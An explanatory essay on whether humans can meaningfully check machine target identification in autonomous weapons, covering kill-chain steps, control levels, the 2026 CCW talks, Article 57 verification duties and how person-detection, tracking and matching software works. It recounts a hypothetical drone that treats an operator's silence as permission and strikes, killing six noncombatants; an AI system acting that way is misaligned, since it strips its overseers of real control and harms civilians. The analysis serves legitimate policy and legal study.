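# Human review of machine target identification in autonomous weapons: where the check falls, and whether it can work

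## Kill chains, autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Simple versions, such as warship guns with an automatic mode for tracking and shooting down incoming missiles, have long existed. The newer worry is that drones and other weapons with cameras and recognition software could pick out people. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely.

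Many governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a coalition of campaign groups want people to keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Most versions of this demand involve a check in which the machine identifies a figure on the ground as an enemy fighter and a supervisor, the person assigned to check the identification, decides whether it is right. Whether anyone can do this from a drone's video in the time available during an attack depends a good deal on how armed forces organise attacks.

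### The steps of an attack

US military doctrine divides an attack into six steps, commonly called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a drone is searching for an armed person near a road that a supply convoy will use in the afternoon.

To *find* is to notice something that could be a target. A commander has told the drone's crew where to look and what for. The camera sweeps the fields beside the road until an analyst, or a program that draws boxes around human figures, picks out a person with a long object on one shoulder. This step involves only a small decision, whether to look again or move on, and a mistake does little harm if somebody catches it later.

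To *fix* is to establish where the figure is and what it is. The crew zooms in, takes coordinates and compares the picture with any other information it has, such as an informant's report or an intercepted call. Positive identification mostly happens at this stage. It is the military requirement to confirm, before engaging, that the person or object in view is the approved target. This can mean category identification, which is judging that a person belongs to a class such as enemy fighter, or individual identification, which is judging that a person is one particular known man. The long object helps only somewhat with the category, because shepherds carry sticks and farmers in many places carry rifles, and it is almost no help in telling one man from another.

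Next the crew has to *track* the person, which becomes difficult if the person walks into an orchard and, a minute later, somebody walks out of the far side. If the crew (or the tracking software) follows the wrong person, a correct identification becomes a false one without anyone making a fresh judgement about who is being followed.

*Target* is also the name of a step in the kill chain. In this step, staff choose a weapon and a moment, estimate who else the blast would reach, check the rules of engagement and get permission from whoever holds the authority. By this point the attackers must also have met the legal duty of target verification, which requires them to do everything feasible to confirm that the target is lawful. Then the crew *engages* by releasing the weapon. For a few seconds afterward, it can still steer some weapons into an empty field. Finally, the attackers *assess* the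 strike, usually to learn whether it had its intended effect and whether to repeat it. An assessment can be complete without anyone checking whether the person killed was in fact a fighter.

So an identification that leads to someone's death depends on the search that produced it. It must still hold after the target has been tracked, and it is then a basis for permission to strike, which another officer may give. Saying that "a human checks" does not specify whether the person checks the search, the identification, the tracking or the permission.

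It also leaves open when the review happens. In deliberate targeting, the staff know about the target in advance. If the man near the road is a bomb-maker whose house analysts have watched for a month, intelligence officers and perhaps a lawyer have read his file before the drone takes off. On the day, the crew still has to confirm that the man at the gate is the man in the file. In dynamic targeting, the target appears unexpectedly, like a figure spotted when the convoy is an hour away, and the crew has to go through the same steps quickly with whatever information it has.

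An autonomous weapon fits this division awkwardly. It matches what its sensors detect against a target profile, a description that people set in advance. They can write the profile as deliberately as they like, but if it describes a class of people, no planner has ever looked at the particular person it matches.

### Approval, veto or nobody

Software can take over work at any of the six steps without making the system an autonomous weapon. A decision-support system, for example, suggests or ranks targets but applies no force itself. The same detection program can be used in either kind of system, so an engineer could not tell which kind it was part of by examining the program alone. It supports a decision if it draws a box around the armed figure on a screen and the crew decides what to do, but it is part of an autonomous weapon if its output triggers the weapon's release.

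Diplomats have drawn the line in much the same place. The working definition in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), covers a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the group's final report of September 2026 excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack determines the specific target and the timing. That exclusion seems to cover a crew that finds its own target, but it is much less clear whether a supervisor who glances at a machine's nomination and presses "approve" has determined the target.

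Military writers distinguish three arrangements for human control. A weapon with a human "in the loop" waits for approval, one with a human "on the loop" attacks unless someone vetoes the attack in time, and one with a human "out of the loop" attacks regardless. Approval and veto differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar at the US Naval War College, uses a fictional case to show why this difference matters in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks its operators for permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating and has not answered. The drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. Although the drone had requested authorisation, the system treated the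 lack of an answer as permission, so in practice the operator had only a veto.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and long-standing campaigner against autonomous weapons, turned these distinctions into a scale in *Staying in the Loop* (2016). Its five levels of supervisory control run from the most human involvement to none.

| Level | Who does what | The drone near the road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and initiates any attack | The crew searches the video, judges the figure and fires |
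| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack | Software marks four figures; the crew picks one, or none |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Software nominates one figure and waits for a yes |
| 4 | A program selects the target and a person has limited time to veto | Software will fire in fifteen seconds unless someone stops it |
| 5 | A program selects the target and attacks with no human involvement | The drone fires and the crew learns of it afterwards |

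Sharkey accepts Level 1 if the person knows the situation in the target area at the time, has time to think about the target and its surroundings, and can break off the attack quickly. Level 2 can be acceptable under the same conditions. Sharkey rejects Level 3, even though a person must approve each attack, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its reliability or the visible evidence warrants. Level 4 has the same problem and also limits the time the person has to decide.

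The objection to level 3 is a claim about how people behave, so experiments can test it. If supervisors given a single nomination catch most of the machine's mistakes, the case for drawing the line between levels 2 and 3 is weak. The scale is also limited because it ranks only how person and program divide the work, and a good check depends on more than that. A level 3 supervisor with ten minutes and sharp video may well know more about the figure by the road than a level 1 crew with neither.

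### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. Trabucco sets out the report's three elements. The first is information. The operator and the planners need to know the context of the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why any specific object was suggested as a target. The second is action, as an attack should start only with a positive act by a human operator. The third is accountability for the outcome, which falls on those who assessed the information and carried out the attack.

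For the drone near the road, the crew would have to know why the software had drawn a box around that particular figure, one of them would have to act before anything happened, and they would be accountable for the result. The action element rules out Sharkey's levels 4 and 5 but, taken alone, permits level 3. Only the information element could protect against reflexive approval, and Article 36's call for "adequate" contextual information doesn't specify how much is needed.

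Trabucco criticizes all three elements. The first adds nothing, because the law of armed conflict already obliges attackers to gather information about a target. Requiring a positive act gives up the main advantage of autonomy, which is to remove slow and error-prone human thinking from that stage. Accountability applies after an attack, so it does not affect how the system performs.

Supporters of the phrase can answer some of these objections reasonably well. An existing duty to gather information does not require that a machine's reasons reach the operator, and that is the part of the element a supervisor would most need. Supporters also accept slower attacks, so the complaint about lost speed restates the disagreement. The point about accountability seems right about the machine, but people who expect to answer for an attack may take more care over it.

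She herself proposes looking for human control over the weapon's whole life: in design, where developers set the limits of its behaviour; in operational planning, where a commander decides whether to use it in a city or over open sea; and only then at the moment of engagement. This includes important decisions that are missed when the argument is only about the operator's last few seconds. It also makes the demand for human control easier to meet. The designer and the planner can both do their jobs well, and the person the weapon targets by the road may still be a farmer whom neither of them has seen.

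Thirteen years on, states have no agreed definition, and it is disputed whether the law requires human control at all. Trabucco reads the law as not requiring it explicitly. Any weapon must comply with existing obligations, but if an autonomous weapon passes legal review, little suggests a further duty of control. Others hold that such a weapon cannot tell fighters from civilians, so human control is the only way to comply. Even those who accept the phrase have not settled how much control is enough or who should exercise it.

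Some governments prefer other terms. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet that standard by judging well when deploying the weapon, even if nobody approves each target, so advocates of a final human check find it too loose. "Meaningful human command", which the Australian researcher Kate Devitt has defended, goes further in the same direction by emphasizing the orders and limits a commander sets beforehand. In 2025 the expert group's chair circulated a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, which seems intended to satisfy both sides.

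### What states decided in Geneva

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, such as the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. In 2023 they told the expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025). The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, as a UN transcript records.

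Under the elements, as 日本時事新聞 summarises them, states should operate these weapons under responsible human command and control, limit target types, duration and area, keep the ability to stop the weapon where feasible, and guard against automation bias. Responsibility cannot pass to a machine. These provisions do not specify what a supervisor should check. The ICRC complained that the group had confirmed general principles but failed to agree on the content of any prohibition or restriction. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

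The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then had to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol negotiated within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States asked for a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a text more easily and apply it at once, that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

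The conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The decision leaves the nature of the instrument open. The group is to specify how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, consider whether that law needs developing, and recommend in 2028 whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument, but it falls well short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

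The accounts mostly agree on which states prevented a stronger outcome, though the decisive bargaining happened behind closed doors and the final document names no objectors. Løvold, who writes for the newsletter of an advocacy group that wants a treaty, reports that Russia refused both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both were gone from the draft by 3:30 a.m. Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026) reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed part of this, saying that some countries, which he did not name, had opposed "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate". According to Jurist, Russia's stated position is that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) relays a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that the United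 States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules.

They were in a minority. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument, though Jurist more carefully described them as at least open to negotiating one. Three weeks earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee that decides by majority, 163 states had voted for a resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained.

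The expert group meets next on 1 March 2027. Until states adopt something it produces, the binding rules on what an attacker must check are those already in the law of war.

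## Which targeting decisions the law requires a person to check

The main rule on checking targets is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object, that it has no special protection like that of hospitals, and that the protocol does not otherwise forbid attacking it. Lawyers treat the rule as customary law, which binds states that never ratified the protocol, such as the United States.

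An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. People are lawful targets if they are enemy fighters or civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, unless they have surrendered or been disabled by wounds or sickness. These rules don't mention machines or explicitly require a person to look at the target, and lawyers disagree about whether they imply such a requirement.

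"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a commander with one surveillance drone and three places to watch does not have to do everything a commander with ten drones could. The duty requires effort, and an attacker can comply with it and still hit the wrong thing. The protocol's negotiators rejected an absolute duty to "ensure" that targets were military because they thought it unrealistic.

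States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Aurel Sari, a law professor at Exeter, collects their positions in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain want reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, which rules out speculation. Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. These differences cause difficulty when a machine gives a numerical confidence score, because somebody has to set the score at which it may act. A score of 51 per cent, if it were a true probability, would satisfy Norway's wording but fall well short of France's.

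Negotiators also argued about who owes the duty. Switzerland and Austria thought it could realistically bind only senior commanders. The British manual now extends it even to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Its test is whether a person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out. Under that test, a supervisor who can refuse a target the machine nominates owes the duty personally, even if the supervisor does little more than press a button several hundred times a day.

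The duty also lasts until the attack. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting someone on an approved list does not satisfy it. The Norwegian manual adds that troops who lose sight of a person must identify that person again, as the drone crew would have to do after its suspect walked into the orchard.

### One vehicle in a valley

Suppose an operator approves the category "mobile rocket launcher" and sends a weapon to search a valley. Half an hour later, the weapon finds a long vehicle with something bulky on its back.

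Sari breaks target verification into four elements. The attacker must gather information, here the weapon's images of the vehicle and whatever intelligence prompted the search of the valley. The attacker must assess how reliable that information is, since the intelligence may be a week old and dust may degrade the images. The third element is legal characterisation, the judgement that a rocket launcher is a military objective and that no rule forbids attacking it. The fourth is individuation, which means confirming that the particular vehicle about to be hit is in fact the rocket launcher, since it might be a lorry carrying pipes.

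The operator decided before the weapon took off that rocket launchers are lawful targets. That decision doesn't establish whether a particular vehicle is a rocket launcher, which Sari argues is the question Article 57 addresses. The article refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and earlier drafts, going back to 1958, were equally specific. Courts have read the law in the same way. When an international tribunal tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. The possibility that enemy forces were somewhere inside the walls was not enough. Israel's Supreme Court, ruling on targeted killings, likewise required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of the particular civilian.

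If the duty to verify applies to the specific person or object, nobody can fully meet it when the weapon is activated, because there is no specific target to verify yet. Part of the verification has to happen after launch.

Sari thinks the weapon itself may do that part. Article 57 places an obligation on people but does not specify which instruments they may use to meet it. In his view, a machine that holds fire whenever its confidence drops below a set level is applying the legal presumption that a doubtful target is civilian. But if people could feasibly make the check and would do so more reliably than the machine, he argues, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to make it, other things being equal. That requirement lapses if the machine is good enough (how good is a separate question) and the military advantage lost by waiting for a person would far outweigh the added protection.

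On this reading, whether the law requires a supervisor to look at the vehicle depends on how well supervisors catch a machine's mistakes and how much delay an army can tolerate. The first is an empirical question, and armies will tend to judge the second in their own favour.

The law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Like identifying the target, this judgement is left until after launch, because attackers can't estimate the harm or the advantage until they know which vehicle they are attacking and who is near it. Sari sees three ways to handle this. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person to make the judgement, which slows the attack. Software can make the judgement, though almost everyone agrees that current systems can't do this adequately. Or programmers can make the weapon break off whenever civilians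 or their property might be at risk, which requires less advanced technology but greatly limits what the weapon can be used for.

### Where people check now

NATO's process for deliberate targeting shows how armed forces divide these tasks when people do most of them. Before analysts look for a target, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves the sets of targets that staff may work on. If analysts then find a rocket launcher, for example, they begin target development. They compile a folder on the launcher's location, function and importance to the enemy, and consult legal advisers about whether attacking it would be lawful. In quality control, staff then check whether the intelligence in the folder is accurate and current.

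At validation, staff formally decide whether the launcher is a lawful target and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. Others then match weapons to it and estimate the harm to civilians, and the joint force commander approves a prioritised list. The aircrew who receive the order must still positively identify the launcher, by eye or with electronic equipment, immediately before they attack.

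People check something at every stage, although software increasingly helps them, especially in finding targets and matching them to profiles. Sari found no existing system that automates the whole sequence. Until the last stage, however, people are checking the target folder. Validation is performed on what Sari calls "an intelligence construct", sometimes weeks before the attack. Verification is complete only when the crew positively identifies an object on the ground as the target in the folder.

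In dynamic targeting a single team often does all of this, and continuous tracking keeps the identification valid until the weapon lands.

Two Dutch researchers have used this process to argue that critics of autonomous weapons look for human control in the wrong place. Mark Roorda argued in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) that people can exercise control during planning, when they decide whether an autonomous weapon suits the task and what limits to put on it. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) and later work, Merel Ekelhof describes compliance with the law as a responsibility many people share, so that it does not depend on one person's decision. Ordinary bombing strongly supports this argument. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, and relies on analysts, lawyers and commanders who have examined it. Few people would say that such an attack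 lacks human control, so it is unclear why an autonomous weapon should need a final look that the pilot doesn't take.

As with Trabucco's proposal, earlier checks cannot correct a mistake made at the end. If the weapon in the valley takes a lorry for a launcher, the lawyer who approved the category will not notice, because the lawyer did not review that vehicle. The comparison with the pilot also fails, because someone examined the particular building before choosing the pilot's coordinates, and no one has examined the vehicle in the valley.

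Planning reduces such mistakes, sometimes by a lot. A careful planner can send the weapon to a place where no lorries go. That lowers the risk across all the weapon's attacks, but it gives no one a chance to notice that a particular attack is going wrong. The final check does not always supply what the earlier ones lack, either. Ekelhof herself points out that a crew can sometimes obtain formal positive identification from a single intelligence source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target.

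### Who does what in two weapons

To see how the four elements divide between people and machines, Sari works through two configurations based on real Israeli weapons.

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and then dives onto a target, in this case an air-defence radar. Before launch, its users define the area and load a library of hostile radar signals. The Harpy compares each emission it detects with the library and attacks if it finds a match. If the radar switches off before impact, the Harpy aborts the attack. Its users don't need to know where any radar is, or whether the area contains one.

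The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera and image-recognition software. In its standard use, the aircrew chooses the type of target and assigns each bomb a particular target. Sari imagines a more permissive use, in which such a weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, ranks the targets it finds, selects one, and tracks it until impact.

| Element | Weapon modelled on the Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
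|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of signals; the weapon listens for emissions | People prepare the target profiles; the weapon searches the area with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the confidence a match needs; the weapon scores the match | People set the confidence a match needs; the weapon scores a match based on learned visual features |
| Characterising in law | People, before launch, for hostile air-defence radars | People, before launch, for each category of vehicle |
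| Individuating the target | The weapon, which attacks as soon as it has a match | The weapon, which also ranks the candidates and tracks the one it chose |

No person checks the particular object in either case. The Harpy is the less worrying of the two because the signal it detects is also what makes the object a military target, and civilians rarely own air-defence radars. The image-recognition weapon relies on visual features as a proxy for the legal category, and a crane lorry may share some of a rocket launcher's features. The weapon could also lose its chosen vehicle and pick up another between detection and impact. If the software kept adjusting its target profiles during use, it could begin to change the legal characterisation that people had made before launch.

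The table assigns legal characterisation entirely to people, which works better for some targets than for others. Approving the category "rocket launcher" almost settles the legal question, because a rocket launcher is military equipment wherever it is (though one that its crew abandoned last month might offer no military advantage). Approving "lorry used by enemy troops" settles much less, since the lorry becomes civilian again when the troops return it. The problem is worse with people, because a fighter who surrenders becomes protected at once, and a weapon that matched the person to a profile a few seconds earlier would have to make a fresh legal judgement. Both of Sari's configurations target equipment, so his division of labour does not carry over easily to the armed figure near the road.

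### Judging every possible strike in advance

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from the premise that machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision. Since nobody intervenes after activation, people must make the legal assessment before activating the weapon. The assessment must cover every strike the weapon might carry out, "whoever or whatever may trigger such strikes", across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

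Nobody could make the required checks for a weapon that roams a city for a week. The ICRC reaches the same conclusion and wants a treaty that would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The treaty would also limit how long and how far the weapons operate and keep them away from places where civilians are present. Users would have to supervise the weapon effectively and be able to intervene and switch it off.

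In the valley, the operator therefore has to know what else could trigger the weapon. A rocket launcher is military by nature, so it is a lawful type of target. If farm lorries use the valley road, and the operator could reasonably expect the weapon to misidentify them as launchers, activating it is itself an indiscriminate attack. If the valley is closed and empty, the operator may activate the weapon for a limited time, watch, and stop it if something changes.

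Sari objects that this cannot satisfy a duty that applies to the specific object, because the operator still hasn't classified the vehicle that the weapon will find. People who hold that machines may never make legal assessments must then either accept that no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, as the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti do, or give up the principle. The ICRC keeps the principle but doesn't accept that all autonomous weapons are unlawful.

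If an operator has good grounds to believe that every object able to trigger the weapon in a closed area is a rocket launcher, the operator has in effect verified whichever one the weapon finds, without inspecting it. This reasoning fails as soon as an unknown vehicle can drive in, and the limits on time, place and type of target exist largely to prevent that. Sari's view and the treaty the ICRC wants would therefore permit much the same attack in an empty valley, though for different reasons. They differ where launchers and lorries share the road. Sari would allow the attack if the machine could tell them apart well enough and a human check was not feasible, while the treaty would forbid it because civilians were present.

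They also differ over how the need for speed affects what the law requires. Sari counts the military disadvantage of delay as one of the circumstances that determine what is feasible. The ICRC replies, in effect, that attackers chose the weapon, and that the rules on precautions may require them to use a slower one if it would have let a person step in and prevent harm. The ICRC's position seems stronger when an army has a real choice of weapons and time to choose, as it usually does against a parked launcher. It is weaker against an incoming missile, which a slower defence may not stop.

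The ICRC puts the legal assessment before launch but still sees a role for the supervisor afterwards. Attackers must keep collecting information during the attack as far as they can, and do everything feasible to cancel it if the target turns out not to be military. Whichever theory is right, a supervisor who sees on the screen that the target is a load of pipes must try to stop the weapon.

The ICRC's case for banning autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on how quickly a person's legal status can change and how hard the signs of that change are to read. Armies have never agreed on a single gesture of surrender. France and Belgium take a white flag to mean surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle may also look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. But the paper excludes decision-support systems from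 its scope. If software nominates a person as a target and a supervisor approves, the proposed ban might not apply, depending on how states define an autonomous weapon.

### "Identify, select, and engage"

Sari traces how the Geneva expert group has, over several years, changed the three verbs it uses to describe autonomous weapons and the conjunctions between them. In 2019 the group agreed to describe these weapons by their autonomy in "the identification, selection or engagement of a target", so autonomy in any one of the three might be enough. A draft of November 2024 had "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the chair removed "identify" on the ground that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Some delegations objected that these were distinct phases and that the shorter wording could blur the line between autonomous weapons and weapons they considered unproblematic.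 "Identify" returned in December 2025, and the draft of June 2026 kept all three verbs, joined by "and".

States that favour "and" want to avoid regulating weapons they already use lawfully, such as homing missiles. But if a system must do all three things by itself to count as autonomous, it doesn't count if a person does any one of them. If "select" means giving final approval, an army could let software find the vehicle, match it to the profile and recommend an attack, then have a person press "yes" each time. Because the person selects, the system would not be an autonomous weapon, even if that person never refused. Delegations that wanted broader wording warned about this loophole.

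A further clause in the June draft addresses part of the problem by allowing a system to count as an autonomous weapon even if a person has defined the set of potential targets or their characteristics. Approving the category "rocket launcher" therefore does not take the weapon in the valley outside the definition. But the same clause excludes attacks in which people determine the specific target, and approving the vehicle on the screen may well meet that exclusion, however little the approver knows about the vehicle.

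Sari would return to "select and engage" and read "select" broadly, to include finding and matching as well as the final choice. States would then ask which of these tasks people perform and which they leave to the machine. This is an improvement, because software that does nearly all of the selecting would no longer fall outside the definition just because a person performs one formal step. But if the definition depends on the absence of human intervention, someone could still argue that pressing "yes" is an intervention. To rule that out, states would have to say what genuine approval requires, for example that the approver has seen the evidence for the match and has had a real opportunity to refuse. The successive definitions Sari traces do not do so.

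The loophole affects the restrictions in any future instrument, but not Article 57. The person who presses "yes" still decides upon an attack, and so must still do everything feasible to verify the target. Approving by reflex is hard to describe as meeting that duty, though it would be difficult to prove afterwards that someone did this.

### The American rule and a stricter default

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on human judgment over the use of force, appears to be current. Sari cited it in the summer of 2026, and that July Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need only an update.

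The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous, not autonomous, if it is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon in the valley is therefore autonomous, because the operator selected only a category. The directive does not forbid a weapon for being autonomous, but senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. It does not require anyone to look at the vehicle. The Pentagon's separate *Law of War Manual* comes closer to requiring this, since it directs attackers to review the reliability of their information and to confirm that the object they are about to attack is the intended target. Like Article 57, the manual leaves open whether software may do the confirming.

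In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, propose that the stricter levels of human control should apply to every weapon by default. States could permit less control only for uses listed in an international agreement. They justify the default by how little anyone knows about how autonomous weapons will behave in the field. In their model, the person in control must act as a fail-safe when the machine goes wrong, be someone a court can hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives and property.

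Under this rule, a person would have to judge the vehicle in the valley, unless states had agreed to an exception for, say, military vehicles in areas closed to civilians. Ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles would be another obvious exception, since they must fire quickly and mostly fire at objects with nobody in them. The proposal has a practical advantage over Sari's test, which in effect lets each army judge whether its own machine is good enough and whether its own supervisors would take too long. But states could not agree in November 2026 to use the word "negotiate", so they are unlikely to agree soon on a default, let alone on a list of exceptions.

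Amoroso went further in a 2020 book, arguing that the duty to take precautions already requires human involvement, partly because people can catch errors that machines make. Sari answers that "everything feasible" cannot mean a human check in all circumstances. But both give the supervisor a legal role that relies heavily on the assumption that a person can catch the machine's errors. The supervisor is useful as a fail-safe only if they can tell, from whatever the weapon's sensors and software supply, that it has misidentified a lorry as a launcher or a farmer as a fighter.

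## How a machine identifies a person and what it shows the supervisor

Software that identifies people in drone video is a chain of programs. One marks human figures in each frame, another follows them from frame to frame, and a third gives each figure a category, such as "armed person". To find a named individual, other programs turn a face, a body shape or a way of walking into a list of numbers and compare it with stored lists. Each program relies on the output of the one before it, so an early mistake can affect the label on the supervisor's screen.

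Armed forces publish little about how their own systems identify people, but academic teams publish a good deal. In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) describe FarSight, a system they built for BRIAR, a research programme on recognising people at long range and from above. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began the programme in November 2021. Its programme summary, *BRIAR* (2025), lists counterterrorism and the protection of military forces among the missions the programme should support. FarSight recognises individuals and does not judge whether someone is a fighter, but any system that picks out people from the air needs the same early steps.

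### Finding a figure and following it

The detector takes a video frame and returns a rectangle around each human figure, with a confidence score. FarSight's main detector occasionally put rectangles around traffic cones and robotic fixtures. The team added a second detector and now keeps a rectangle only if it also finds a body there with a confidence of at least 0.7. This removed many of the mistakes, though two detectors trained on similar pictures may well make some of the same ones.

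Detection gets harder as a person takes up fewer pixels in the image. If each pixel covers five centimetres, a standing adult seen from the side is about 35 pixels tall, and the head is about five. From directly overhead, the same adult is a patch roughly ten pixels wide. A longer lens puts more pixels on the person but covers less ground. *Scale-Aware Vision-Language Adaptation for Extreme Far-Distance Video Person Re-identification* (2026) reports that even strong detectors can fail badly at extreme distances, and that a person looks very different from above than from the ground.

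The tracker links the rectangles from successive frames into tracks. Each track has a number and should contain only one person. A track breaks when somebody leaves the picture and comes back, and tracks can swap when people cross. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three people overlap, and twenty frames later a standard tracker has given one person another's number. FarSight reduces such swaps by storing a numerical description of each figure's appearance and checking later rectangles against it. That should help less when everyone is dressed alike or is only a few pixels tall.

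The system attaches the label and score to the number the tracker gives each person. If a suspect and a farmer are both in an orchard near a convoy's road and the tracker swaps their numbers, the farmer walks out with the suspect's label and score, and the supervisor's screen may not show that anything has changed.

### Why "armed person" does not mean "enemy fighter"

For category identification, a classifier takes the part of the image inside the rectangle and scores it against a list of labels that the developers fixed in advance. Suppose the labels are "rifle", "tool" and "empty hands", and the program's raw scores for them are 2, 1 and 0. A common formula raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each raw score and divides by the total:

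e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 0.67

The screen would then show "rifle, 67 per cent". The three scores always add up to 100 per cent, so a crutch, which has no label, still has to be classed as one of the three. The 67 per cent is a true probability only if about two thirds of the figures that get this score are carrying rifles. Developers can check this on test footage, but the result may not hold where the clothing, the terrain or the proportion of armed people is different. Size is again a problem because, at five centimetres per pixel, a rifle is a line about 18 pixels long and one pixel thick, and a shepherd's stick looks much the same.

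Even a correct "rifle" label does not establish whether the person may lawfully be attacked. In a war between regular armies, a uniform mostly answers that question, although the wearer may be a medic or may be trying to surrender. Many armed groups wear no uniform, and whether somebody belongs to one depends largely on what that person does for it. A farmer guarding sheep with a rifle and a fighter waiting for the convoy may look identical from above for several minutes. They differ in where they came from, whom they have been talking to and what they do when the convoy appears.

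"Enemy fighter" is a legal status that people infer from conduct and context. Developers can use "fighter" as a label, but the output then means only that the figure resembles people whom annotators labelled as fighters in the training pictures. If the annotators guessed from beards and pickup trucks, the software will reproduce their guesses. Developers could train software to detect conduct that almost establishes on video that someone is a fighter, such as firing a mortar at troops, but most of the people an army wants to identify are doing something much less distinctive.

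### Matching one person against stored people

Individual identification has a more definite answer, because the man at the gate either is or is not the bomb-maker in the file. To compare images of the two, a program called an encoder turns each image into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Its developers adjust it until images of the same person produce vectors pointing in nearly the same direction and images of different people produce vectors pointing in different directions. Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026) used vectors of 512 numbers for both faces and bodies in *TransFIRA+*.

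The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length 1, the program computes it by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. If each face had only two numbers and the filmed man's vector were (0.6, 0.8), a stored vector of (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a stored vector of (1, 0) would score 0.6. The first stored person is the better match, but the program needs a threshold, a minimum score, before it can report that he and the filmed man are the same person.

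*NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025), a presentation of tests by the US standards institute, illustrates how thresholds work. A camera films a woman, Marcia, the tracker breaks her walk into three tracks, and the software searches its stored faces once for each track. One search puts Marcia at the top with a score of 4.498. The other two put another woman, Mary, at the top with scores of 3.142 and 2.901. At a threshold of 4.0, the system returns only Marcia. At 3.0, it also returns Mary, which is a false match, meaning that the machine reports that a person fits an identity or a profile when they do not. At 4.5, it returns nobody and so misses Marcia.

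Under NIST's scoring, that clip is a success at 4.0 because one of the three tracks produced the right name. It would be only a partial success for someone attacking Marcia, because the weapon has to hit the figure that produced the match, and the tracker has just lost her twice.

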